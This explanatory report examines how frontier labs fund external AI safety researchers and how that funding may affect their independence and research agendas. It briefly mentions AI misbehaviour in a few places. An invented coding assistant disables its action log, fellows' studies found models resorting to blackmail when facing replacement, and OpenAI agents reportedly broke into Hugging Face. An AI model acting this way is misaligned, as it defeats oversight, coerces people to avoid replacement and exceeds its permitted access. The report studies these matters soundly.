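# Funding external AI safety researchers: effects on independence and research agendas

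## Who pays outside AI safety researchers, and what does independence mean?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The harm may come from people misusing a system, from faults, or from a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Some of the work is technical, such as testing what a model can do or inspecting its inner workings, and some concerns policy.

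Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, employ their own safety researchers. External researchers do the same kinds of work but are not employed by the lab that supports them or whose models they study. They include university academics, staff of nonprofit research organisations, fellows on placements of a few months, and individuals living on a single grant. Outside work carries weight because a lab has an interest in what the public believes about its products, but the labs provide some of the funding for that work.

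### Where the money comes from

External researchers receive support through five channels. In a lab-sponsored programme, a frontier lab pays for a fellowship, a grant scheme or free access to its models, and sets the terms. Anthropic, for instance, opened applications in November 2026 for a Residency that pays senior people from other technical fields to spend six weeks to six months on safety research. A company can also give in-kind (non-cash) support, such as model use, computing time, office space or mentoring. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, offers credits worth up to $50,000 on its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

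A pooled fund has several contributors, and a separate body chooses the grantees. Backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, along with British, Canadian and Australian public bodies and several philanthropies. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), nobody has published what each backer gave, so the labs' share of the money is unknown.

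Foundations and individual donors also fund external AI safety researchers. The largest of them, Coefficient Giving, draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It set out its commitments in September 2026 in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Governments pay researchers directly too. Canada and Germany did so when they backed LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

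The last channel is the paid contract, in which a lab hires a third-party evaluator to test its models or check its safety claims. The closest public example is reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its internal models and systems. Access agreements don't always involve a fee, so some or all of these four may be unpaid.

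| Channel | Figure | Date | What it measures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab-sponsored programmes | $350,000–500,000 | November 2026 | Pay of one Anthropic resident, as a yearly rate | Anthropic |
| Pooled funds | over £27 million | November 2026 | The whole Alignment Project, all backers together | Manifund |
| Foundations and donors | over $1 billion | September 2026 | One foundation's expected 2026 commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field | Coefficient Giving |
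| Governments | C$300 million | September 2026 | Canadian and German support for LawZero | BetaKit |
| Paid contracts | 4 agreements | November 2026 | Organisations with access to OpenAI's internal systems | ITPro |

These figures measure different things, so adding them up would be misleading. Manifund's table of thirteen funders is a better guide to relative size. Their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder may give through another. Labs have openly granted far less cash. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the large AI developers, set up an AI Safety Fund of "$10 million+", and OpenAI pledged $2 million in *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* (November 2026).

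The labs' share of the total depends on how the OpenAI Foundation is classified. The Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026, which would make it the second-largest funder on the list. The labs' share is around 13% if that money counts as lab funding, but negligible if it counts as foundation funding. By November 1, the Foundation had still not published a list of the safety-related grants it had described in June as nearly final.

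In-kind support is mostly missing from these sums. Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI developers train on, committed computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety of AI agents. Manifund reasonably keeps that out of its main table, since a company's valuation of its own product is hard to compare with cash. Free model use is also hard to value, though the amounts are smaller, and a mentor's hours usually have no published price. Private contracts between labs and evaluators are missing too, unless one side announces them. Even foundation records are incomplete. Coefficient Giving's public database does not include its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new organisation called Resolution.

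### How the sources of money changed

Before 2023, funding was small and came mainly from philanthropy. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history based on one author's table of 323 events, reports that technical safety funding from the dominant donor, then called Open Philanthropy, rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $81.7 million in 2021. The donor's 2017 total was $43.2 million, of which $30 million went to an AI lab, OpenAI.

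Relying on a few donors was also risky. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety work between February and August 2022. The exchange collapsed that November, the grants stopped, and some recipients had to return money.

Grant schemes backed by labs date from late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum announced its AI Safety Fund that October and spent most of it in 2024 and 2025. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund until the institute closed in 2025, when the Forum took over. As of November 2026, Manifund finds no new grantees for the year and says the fund appears to be winding down.

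Lab fellowships and government-run funds grew in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic built its Residency on an existing Fellows Program. Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences, a British government agency and others in a call offering up to $10 million in total for research on systems of interacting AI agents. Two US public agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, now offer university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work.

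*A genealogy of AI safety* is probably wrong to claim that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. It counts only itemised grants, which total about $335 million from all funders for 2024 through June 2026, whereas Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million in two years ($168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025). The largest government entry also includes the British government's own AI taskforce, so part of that money funded a public body rather than external researchers. However, more governments now fund AI safety research.

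### Conflict of interest

A researcher has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest, such as income, could affect their professional judgement, whether or not it does. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict of interest when hearing a case involving that company, even if the ruling is fair. Saying that a lab-funded researcher has a conflict of interest therefore describes their position without accusing them of wrongdoing.

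The distinction matters because people are poor judges of their own bias. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) draws on medical studies in which physicians said financial incentives did not sway them, when measurably they did. Even small gifts had an effect, because people tend to return favours. The size of the effect may not carry over to safety researchers, who don't prescribe products, but the tendency to return favours doesn't depend on prescribing. A fellow who has spent months with generous colleagues also has more to reciprocate than a physician who was given a free lunch.

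Hagendorff and Meding also searched 10,772 papers from three large machine learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. Between 15% and 20% of the purely academic papers named a company in their acknowledgements. Three papers in the whole set contained an explicit conflict of interest statement. The method is crude. A company may be named because its staff gave comments, and a search for two fixed terms misses disclosures that use different words. The data are also old and cover machine learning in general. Even so, a better search would probably still find that such statements were rare.

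Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that a company can shift a field even if no individual scientist is biased, by funding earnest scientists whose existing views suit it.

### Five questions about independence

People often speak of independence as if a researcher either had it or lacked it. It is easier to examine as five separate questions:

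1. Who chooses the topic?
2. Who controls the methods?
3. Who controls access to the models?
4. Who decides on publication?
5. Who pays the researcher next year?

An invented case shows why these questions need separate answers. A lab pays a fellow for six months to measure how well its coding assistant follows instructions. During this work, she notices that the assistant sometimes switches off the log of its actions, in 18 of 200 long sessions and 1 of 200 short ones. The flaw is serious because customers rely on that log to catch misbehaviour.

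Her topic was instruction-following, and the log was not part of it. The lab may gladly let her change course, or her mentor may ask her to finish the agreed project first, as many supervisors elsewhere would. Programmes differ in how much choice they give researchers. Residents at Anthropic work on problems that its researchers outline, matched to the resident's interests, whereas Thinking Machines Lab lists directions it likes and invites other proposals. MATS, a large research programme for newcomers, pays its fellows $1,250 a week and pairs them with mentors from major labs, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026). A lab employee can therefore influence a fellow's choice of topic even though the lab doesn't pay the stipend.

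If she goes ahead, she has to decide whether to report a failure rate of 9% in long sessions, 0.5% in short ones, or just under 5% overall. All three are accurate, and if most customers run short sessions, a mentor could argue in good faith for leading with the 0.5%. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a real dispute of this kind over research on Meta's platforms. Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.1) in a study of benefits to well-being. Collaborative studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election applied a stricter standard that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. One of those studies found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump after people left the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after it, so the result counted as not significant, though it would have passed the lenient threshold. The case shows that a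 choice most readers never notice can determine whether a finding counts as significant. It does not prove manipulation, because the stricter standard is good practice and the studies had different designs.

The fellow needs training records, and perhaps an unreleased version of the model, to find out why the assistant disables the log, and only the lab can supply them. The lab can also withdraw the version she tested, and then nobody outside can repeat her experiment. OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators promise unusually deep access, including to source code and training data. Critics quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* object that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages and that Apollo Research may talk freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask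 to speak to other employees and that it expects the access to deepen.

Then she writes a paper. Many sponsors and access providers reserve the right to review a paper before publication, which may let them comment on it, delay it or even block it. Here the lab asks for three months to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. The request is sensible, but if a new model comes out in the meantime, her paper will describe a problem in a product that nobody uses any more. A sponsor can fund research without keeping this power. Teams in the child safety research network that OpenAI supports keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

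A researcher whose fellowship is ending may want a job at the lab, or at least a renewal, and she knows that people at the lab will read her paper when she applies. This can affect how she words the abstract even if nobody threatens her. It might equally make her bolder if the lab is known to hire people who find serious flaws.

Organisations face the same question with larger sums. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Redwood could criticise OpenAI without risking its main income, since Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, presents its range of funders as compatible with both growth and independence in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Yet donors' future money may depend on the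 AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next wave of philanthropic funding to the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Researchers with secure funding also still depend on labs for access, since even a professor with a permanent post and a public grant has to ask the lab for the training records.

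## What do the labs' programmes offer, and on what terms?

How much a fellow can do with an awkward finding depends partly on the terms she accepted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab each publish some of their terms. Anthropic has run its Fellows Program since early 2025 and taken on more than 200 people. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar Safety Fellowship in April, to run from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. OpenAI promised a monthly stipend but didn't give the amount, so the fellowship's pay and computing figures in the table come from a Brazilian press report, Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026).

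Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) is a full contract covering the company's grants of credits on Tinker, its model-training service. Anthropic and OpenAI also give outside researchers small amounts of free use of their APIs, the interfaces that let other software call a model. Anthropic explains its conditions in *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), and OpenAI explains its own on the application page for its Researcher Access Program.

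| | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Thinking Machines Lab grants | Anthropic and OpenAI access programmes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 4 months | Nearly 5 months | Up to 6 months | OpenAI's credits last 12 months |
| Who chooses the topic | Mentors pitch projects; fellows choose one and shape it | Not published, apart from priority areas | Applicant proposes, company selects | Applicant proposes, company selects |
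| Mentor | Anthropic researchers | OpenAI researchers | None, but scheduled check-ins | None |
| Pay | $3,850 a week | $3,850 a week (press report) | None | None |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | Up to $15,000 a month (press report) | Up to $50,000 in Tinker credits | Usually $1,000 in credits |
| Model access | Mainly public APIs and open-source models | API credits, no internal systems | Tinker, perhaps other company services | Publicly available models |
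| Expected output | A public output, such as a paper | A paper, benchmark or dataset | The proposed research | None stated |
| Ownership | No public rule | No public rule | Researcher keeps it; company gets a permanent licence | None stated |
| Confidentiality | No public rule | No public rule | Company owes the researcher none | None stated |
| Review before publication | No public rule | No public rule | Written approval for most work | OpenAI asks for none; Anthropic states none |

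Fellows at Anthropic and OpenAI presumably sign an agreement covering ownership and confidentiality, as people on research placements usually do. Neither company appears to have published its agreement. Applicants and readers of fellows' papers therefore can't tell from the programme pages whether the company could delay publication.

Google and Microsoft have funded outside safety research through shared schemes. Both contributed to the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and Google DeepMind co-sponsored the call for research on interacting agents. Both schemes have several funders, so neither shows what terms Google or Microsoft would set alone.

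### Topics, access and publication

Anthropic's fellows choose among projects that its researchers have pitched, and the questions have to fit the company's research priorities. OpenAI has not said who picks the project in its fellowship. It also supplies mentors to the MATS training programme, where most fellows in the *OpenAI Safety Team* stream work on something that fits their mentors' ongoing research. OpenAI's own fellowship may well run the same way.

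Thinking Machines Lab leaves more to the applicant. Its *Safety Research Grants* lists four criteria for judging a proposal: relevance to model safety, feasibility, whether the metrics measure what they are meant to, and how simple and general the method is. The company still selects grantees at its sole discretion.

So the researchers who get the most money and attention have the least say over their topic. This makes sense because a newcomer with four months will get further on a problem her mentor already understands. But it also means a fellowship mostly adds people to work the lab already wanted done, rather than paying outsiders to investigate their own suspicions.

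The fellowships offer little privileged access. Anthropic has its fellows work mainly with open-source models and public APIs, and OpenAI does not give its fellows access to its internal systems. A fellow who needed training records to explain a fault would have no right to them under either programme. These limits allow other researchers with a similar budget to repeat most of the work, but they also keep fellows from studying some of the questions where outside scrutiny would be most useful, such as how a model behaves before its release.

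Among the labs' published terms, Thinking Machines' are the strictest on publication. The company claims no ownership of the research and encourages grantees to publish under an open licence. But before publishing, a grantee must send the company any work that "uses, incorporates or is based on" its materials, or that refers to the company at all, and wait for written approval. The company sets no deadline for answering and lists no grounds for refusal. The grants pay for experiments run on Tinker, and the rule probably covers all of them, because the company's materials appear to include components of its services.

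The company must also approve any acknowledgement of the funding, including its wording. A grantee could therefore be unable to meet a journal's requirement to name her sponsors until the company answers. Another clause makes her responsible for the company's legal costs if her research leads to a claim against it, while the company caps its own liability to her at $100. A university with a legal department might negotiate a separate agreement, which would override these terms, but someone working alone will find that harder.

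A researcher who signs the contract has to rely on the company's goodwill, though none of this proves that Thinking Machines wants to suppress criticism. Lawyers tend to draft broadly, and the company said in its announcement that it welcomes negative results on at least one topic, safeguards that survive tampering. The scheme is also too new to have much of a record. Applications closed on September 25, 2026, and the company promised to review them within a week, so few papers can have reached the approval stage by November.

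OpenAI takes nearly the opposite approach to research that uses its API. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes publications about its models, including their weaknesses. It asks researchers to report security problems immediately but does not ask to approve papers. The policy's sample wording refers to GPT-3, so the policy is probably several years old, but OpenAI still directs applicants for research credits to it.

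Both companies hold researchers on their access programmes to the same usage policies as ordinary customers, even though red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) can look just like misuse. Anthropic's enforcement staff act when an account's violations pass a threshold, whatever their purpose. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption, and people who study jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) can apply to a separate bounty programme. Red-teamers with no contact at Anthropic are in a weaker position, and they may also have the least reason to be lenient towards the company.

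Access to unreleased models is even less secure. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to test forthcoming models, but its *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed the company to end their access without notice.

### What a fellowship is worth

One Anthropic fellowship is worth around $127,000, not counting benefits, workspace and the mentor's time. The stipend of $3,850 a week comes to about $66,700 over four months, and computing and other research costs add roughly $60,000.

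That sum is large compared with typical grants to individuals. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes many small grants, paid out $5,363,105 in 141 grants between May 2023 and March 2024. The average grant was about $38,000, so one fellowship costs as much as three of them. The comparison is rough because those grants vary in length and not all of them pay for AI safety research. Some useful work needs far less money. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 awards averaging about $650, most of them for computing and model use.

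The pay also compares well with a student's. In 2023 OpenAI offered graduate students in AI safety a stipend of $75,000 for a year, well above an ordinary doctoral stipend. An Anthropic fellow earns almost as much in four months. Constellation, the Berkeley research centre that hosts fellows from both labs, pays $8,400 a month on its own Astra fellowship, about half the Anthropic rate. Astra's computing budget matches Anthropic's, at around $15,000 a month for each fellow doing experiments. A researcher who chose Astra over a lab's fellowship would therefore earn less but still have the computing needed for the work.

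Rates have risen quickly. Anthropic launched its programme with 10 to 15 places at $2,100 a week for six months, plus about $10,000 a month for research costs. Weekly pay has since risen by 83%, but the total per fellow has risen only from about $115,000 to $127,000 because placements are now shorter. OpenAI then matched Anthropic's rates, if the press report is right. Its fellowship lasts 21 weeks, so a fellow who used the full computing allowance would receive around $150,000 in money and computing.

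Anthropic's programme appears to have become a significant funder. If 200 fellows had each received between $115,000 and $127,000, the total would be $23–25 million. The true figure is probably lower, since some fellows will not have used their whole computing budget, and any credits for Anthropic's own models cost the company less than their list price. Even so, the programme may well now be larger than the AI Safety Fund that four large companies set up together.

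### Superalignment Fast Grants

A sponsor's reorganisation can affect outside researchers, as an earlier OpenAI scheme shows. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. The team launched a grant programme that December, but OpenAI later dissolved the team, according to Website Planet's *OpenAI Dissolves Superalignment Team*.

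OpenAI, in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, offered $10 million through its *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half for a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in the field, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

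The topics closely followed the problem the team was working on. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation studies what a capable model learns from a supervisor less capable than itself, as a human would be. Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems. OpenAI also wanted research on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, which might produce a lie detector for AI. Its other topics included honesty and ways of testing models.

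Applications closed on February 18, 2024, according to a notice that Northwestern University gave its researchers. Three months later, in May, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, quit and the team ceased to exist. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024) relayed a Wired report that OpenAI would fold the team's work into its other research and that co-founder John Schulman would lead research on risks. Schulman soon left OpenAI too, and Anthropic listed both him and Leike as potential mentors for its first fellows, who were to start in March 2025.

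OpenAI seems to have honoured at least some of the grants. On November 13, 2024, six months after the team dissolved, Oxford's Department of Engineering Science announced that it had won one. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) puts the acceptance rate below 2%. University announcements often lag behind awards, so OpenAI may have made the decision before May. But grantees lost the people at OpenAI who had chosen the topics and had most reason to use the results.

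OpenAI does not appear to have run a second round, but it has since supported outside researchers in other ways, including the child safety grants and the new fellowship. The UK AI Security Institute puts OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, so OpenAI's share at least is public, despite Manifund's account of the fund. Chalfant (2026) reported in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that OpenAI also gave $1 million to 14 policy projects in August 2026.

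### Training researchers or buying reputation

The labs say they pay outsiders because the field needs more people. When Anthropic launched its fellowship, it wrote that many talented engineers were interested in AI safety but unsure how to move into it. It had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and it wanted a wider range of perspectives. OpenAI says it aims to support independent research and develop "the next generation of talent". Both labs are open about their interest in recruiting, and over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows have joined the company.

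Anthropic says one of its fellows developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples, and that this became a key part of the safeguards on its more dangerous models. Other fellows tested 16 models from several labs in simulated companies and found that some resorted to blackmail when facing replacement, which was bad publicity for the industry.

Most fellows also publish. In January 2026 Anthropic said over 80% of them had produced papers, and by November it said over 65% had published work from the fellowship. The drop may not mean much, because the programme had grown and recent fellows had less time to publish.

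Critics suspect that the programmes are an inexpensive way to gain a reputation for taking safety seriously. Their best-known example is the launch of OpenAI's fellowship. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that the company announced it on April 6, hours after the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They had reported that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams and dropped safety from the most significant activities listed in its tax filings. When they asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied that it was "not, like, a thing". Farrow himself pointed out the timing of the fellowship announcement.

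The timing is weak evidence of why OpenAI created the fellowship. The fellowship already had dates, mentors and a workspace, so OpenAI could not have designed it in those few hours. OpenAI did know that the journalists were working on the story and could have chosen the day of the announcement to reduce the story's impact, but that would explain the date more than the decision to create the programme. Competition for the same researchers would explain that decision as well as the story would, since Anthropic had been running a very similar fellowship for a year.

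OpenAI's treatment of its own staff gives the critics a better argument. The company dissolved its Superalignment team, then its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. An employee on such a team may see a model before release and object to it. Fellows have no internal access, and Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*, notes that people on such programmes typically have no direct authority over product releases. OpenAI gave no details of how it would use fellows' findings in product decisions. If the company cut its internal safety work while paying outsiders who lack internal access, it would gain credit for safety and face less internal resistance.

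But the work of these teams may have continued after they closed. OpenAI said it was moving the Superalignment research to other groups, and in 2026 it still had enough safety researchers to supply mentors for the fellowship. To settle whether the work continued, we would need to know how many people inside OpenAI worked on safety before and after each closure, and how much computing power they had.

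The programme documents don't show the labs' motives either. They show that Anthropic is spending substantial money and a good deal of its researchers' time, which is hard to reconcile with a pure publicity exercise. But a lab would offer paid, mentored placements that end in a public paper whether it wanted trained researchers, recruits or good press, and the labs most likely want all three.

A lab's response to an unwelcome result would be more informative, but for OpenAI's fellowship there is nothing to examine yet. OpenAI was due to notify successful applicants by July 25, 2026, and start the programme on September 14. As of late November, it does not appear to have announced the fellows or their projects. The fellows' papers, benchmarks and datasets are due by February 5, 2027.

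## Does a sponsor's money change which questions get studied?

A sponsor's money influences which projects begin, so it can shape a field before anyone has results. An agenda effect occurs when the source of funding changes which questions researchers study. Even if every paper in a field is accurate, this effect can leave researchers knowing a lot about one problem and almost nothing about another.

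### How an agenda shifts

Suppose a doctoral student wants to study who should compensate people when an AI agent harms them. A lab's call for grant proposals lists interpretability and robustness (how reliably a model behaves on unusual inputs). Her original idea would probably lose, so she proposes an interpretability project that also interests her. Her mentor at the lab suggests a version close to his own work, because he can help most with that. The experiments produce several odd results, each an obvious next paper for which she already has the code. When she later runs a research group, she teaches her students the methods she knows. Ten years later, neither she nor her students have worked on the compensation question, though nobody told her to drop it.

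Money from a university or a foundation can have the same effect, but *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (Kirkham, 2022) describes how companies have some extra influence in computer science. Universities often judge academics by their grant income, so a company grant helps an academic's career as well as funding the work. A department may also top up a small grant from a company such as Facebook to fund a full doctoral scholarship, which lets the company influence several years of research while paying for only part of it. Public funders often favour applicants who already have an industrial partner, and Kirkham notes that one British research council listed Microsoft Research as a partner on more than £340 million of funding. That total is weak evidence of how much Microsoft influenced each project, since a partner's role can be small. Kirkham is arguing for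 reform and doesn't measure how many research topics changed.

### Evidence from health research

Health researchers have spent much longer studying how sponsorship affects research agendas. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) is a scoping review, which maps the existing studies on a question without combining their results into one estimate. The team searched three databases for work up to September 2017 and found 36 relevant articles across several industries.

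Nineteen of these articles compared research topics by sponsor and showed that companies tend to favour questions about things they can sell. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) gives the example that food companies typically fund research on single nutrients rather than whole diets. A company can add a nutrient to a product and advertise it, but it has little use for a finding about diets in general. Another seven articles analysed internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. Companies in these industries had used conferences and committees to promote research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits. The last ten articles reported what researchers thought. In these, industry funding was associated with a shift towards applied, commercial work, and researchers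 who had accepted industry money tended to view its role more favourably than those who hadn't.

Fabbri also led a study of research sponsored by food companies. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40% of the projects looked at physical activity and 10% at highly processed foods. That balance would suit a soft-drink company, because it draws attention to exercise and away from sugar. But only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars had published enough detail for Fabbri's team to analyse, so the percentages may not describe the whole industry.

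Comparisons of this kind show what sponsors pay for, but not what the same scientists would have studied otherwise. Coca-Cola may have found people who already worked on exercise. Surveys are limited because researchers may not notice the outside influences on their own choices, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out. The same article says that studies disagree about whether links with industry have skewed academic agendas.

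The internal documents are better evidence of intent, because company staff wrote down what they hoped to achieve. Researchers can read them largely because of lawsuits. *The 'snowball effect'*, a study of scientists who took alcohol-industry money early in their careers, notes that US legal cases led to the release of over 70 million pages from tobacco companies. Nothing comparable exists for AI labs' research funding, so it would be wrong to assume either that the labs have a similar strategy or that they don't.

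### How much money it takes to move a scientist

A sponsor's influence on the research agenda also depends on how willing researchers are to change direction. Myers (2020) studied this in *The Elasticity of Science*, using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also issues calls for proposals on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children, and typically sets aside $2–3 million for each call.

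Myers measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier publications, using software that scores two documents as similar when both make heavy use of the same rare topics. He then examined about 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the scientist applied in about 5 of every 10,000. In one version of his model, which accounts for expected competition, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's past work raised the chance of applying by 17.5 per 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by only 4.1. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) adds that the effect of similarity is concentrated among the closest matches. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

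Myers uses the ratio between the two effects to estimate that moving a scientist one standard deviation further from their past work takes about a fourfold increase in expected grant funding. That distance is modest. In his example, a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys would be making an unusually close move by testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and about an average one by working on a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. An earlier summary of the work, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million in grant money to make a 30% change in their research, which is more than any common NIH grant provides.

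Winning a targeted grant still changed what people worked on. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the grant call's objectives. Both differences faded after four to five years.

So a small grant probably won't turn an established cryptographer into an interpretability researcher. A sponsor can more easily change a field by picking people whose interests already match its own, or by reaching people before they specialise. The dollar figures don't apply to AI safety, however. Medical scientists may own single pieces of equipment that cost more than $100,000, whereas someone changing topic in AI safety mostly needs new software and rented computing. NIH staff also use these calls to fill gaps in the agency's research, so researchers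 may have been unusually reluctant to take up the topics.

Newcomers, such as software engineers who have never done safety research, have even less to give up, and Anthropic recruits fellows regardless of previous experience. One Anthropic fellowship, worth roughly $127,000, may therefore influence a newcomer's research direction more than several million dollars would influence a professor's.

### What the labs study themselves

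Nobody seems to have measured how lab money has changed what external AI safety researchers study. The closest evidence is about the labs' own papers, which are relevant because lab staff mentor the fellows and help choose their projects.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It covers research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. The researchers searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, found 80 papers, and put each one in the best-fitting of 11 categories. Sixty-nine of the papers fell into four categories: improving human feedback, interpretability, robustness and safety evaluations.

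They also asked whether each kind of research would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback does well on usefulness, since training a model on people's ratings also makes it more pleasant to use. On this basis they expected companies to go on neglecting three areas:

- **Model organisms of misalignment** are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, so that they can study the fault. The work could alarm the public and encourage regulation. It could also make a company look negligent in court if it had known about a danger.
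- **Multi-agent safety** concerns harm from AI systems interacting with each other, as when pricing programs collude. It may be unclear which company is to blame, so each has less reason to work on it.
- **Safety by design** looks for kinds of AI that are safer from the start, for instance through mathematical proofs about how a system will behave. It might take years and produce less capable products.

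These counts are out of date, and they were incomplete even in 2024. The search relied partly on words in titles and on where the first author worked, so it missed some of DeepMind's research on interacting agents. It also left out unpublished work, such as robustness research that companies may keep private to avoid helping attackers.

More recent counts are larger but measure slightly different things. In *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 generative AI papers published by five companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They found that the companies' work was concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, while policy, governance and risks after release consistently got little attention. This isn't fully independent confirmation of the 2024 mapping,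 because Strauss and colleagues reused its data on papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers from across the field, dated 2020 to 2025, and 72% were about interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training. About 1% studied people, 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system. Academic safety research therefore has much the same gap around real-world use as the companies' research.

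Lab money could explain the resemblance, but there are simpler explanations. Almost all of these papers appeared at conferences on machine learning and language processing, where experiments scored by computer are the norm and much cheaper than studying a hospital that uses AI. Universities can also influence labs. The resemblance also depends on how papers are categorized. *Brainrot* (2026) sorted them by type of harm and found that information hazards, such as leaks of private data, were the most common topic, followed by discrimination and hate speech. Large technology companies' own safety work had the same order of emphasis. *Brainrot* also counted over 2,000 safety papers at leading conferences in 2025 alone, nearly as many as *Whose Safety?* found in six years, so the two must define safety very differently.

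### What the fellowships ask for

The labs' fellowship lists are a more direct test of what they want from outsiders. The table compares them with the 2024 mapping.

| Research area | Company papers, 2022–24 | Expectation in 2024 | Anthropic's fellowship list | OpenAI's fellowship list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | 31 | Remain common | Scalable oversight | Not named |
| Interpretability | 19 | Remain common | Named | Not named |
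| Robustness | 10 | Remain common | Named | Named |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Remain common | Not named | Named |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Grow somewhat | Named | Agentic oversight |
| Model organisms | 1 | Stay neglected | Named | Not named |
| Safety by design | 2 | Stay neglected | Not named | Not named |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Stay neglected | Not named | Not named |

Anthropic's list dates from January 2026 and OpenAI's from April. Both only give examples, so a topic missing from them may still be allowed. Some of the matches are also loose. For example, a project on agentic oversight, which means supervising AI agents, might not assume that the agent is working against its developer.

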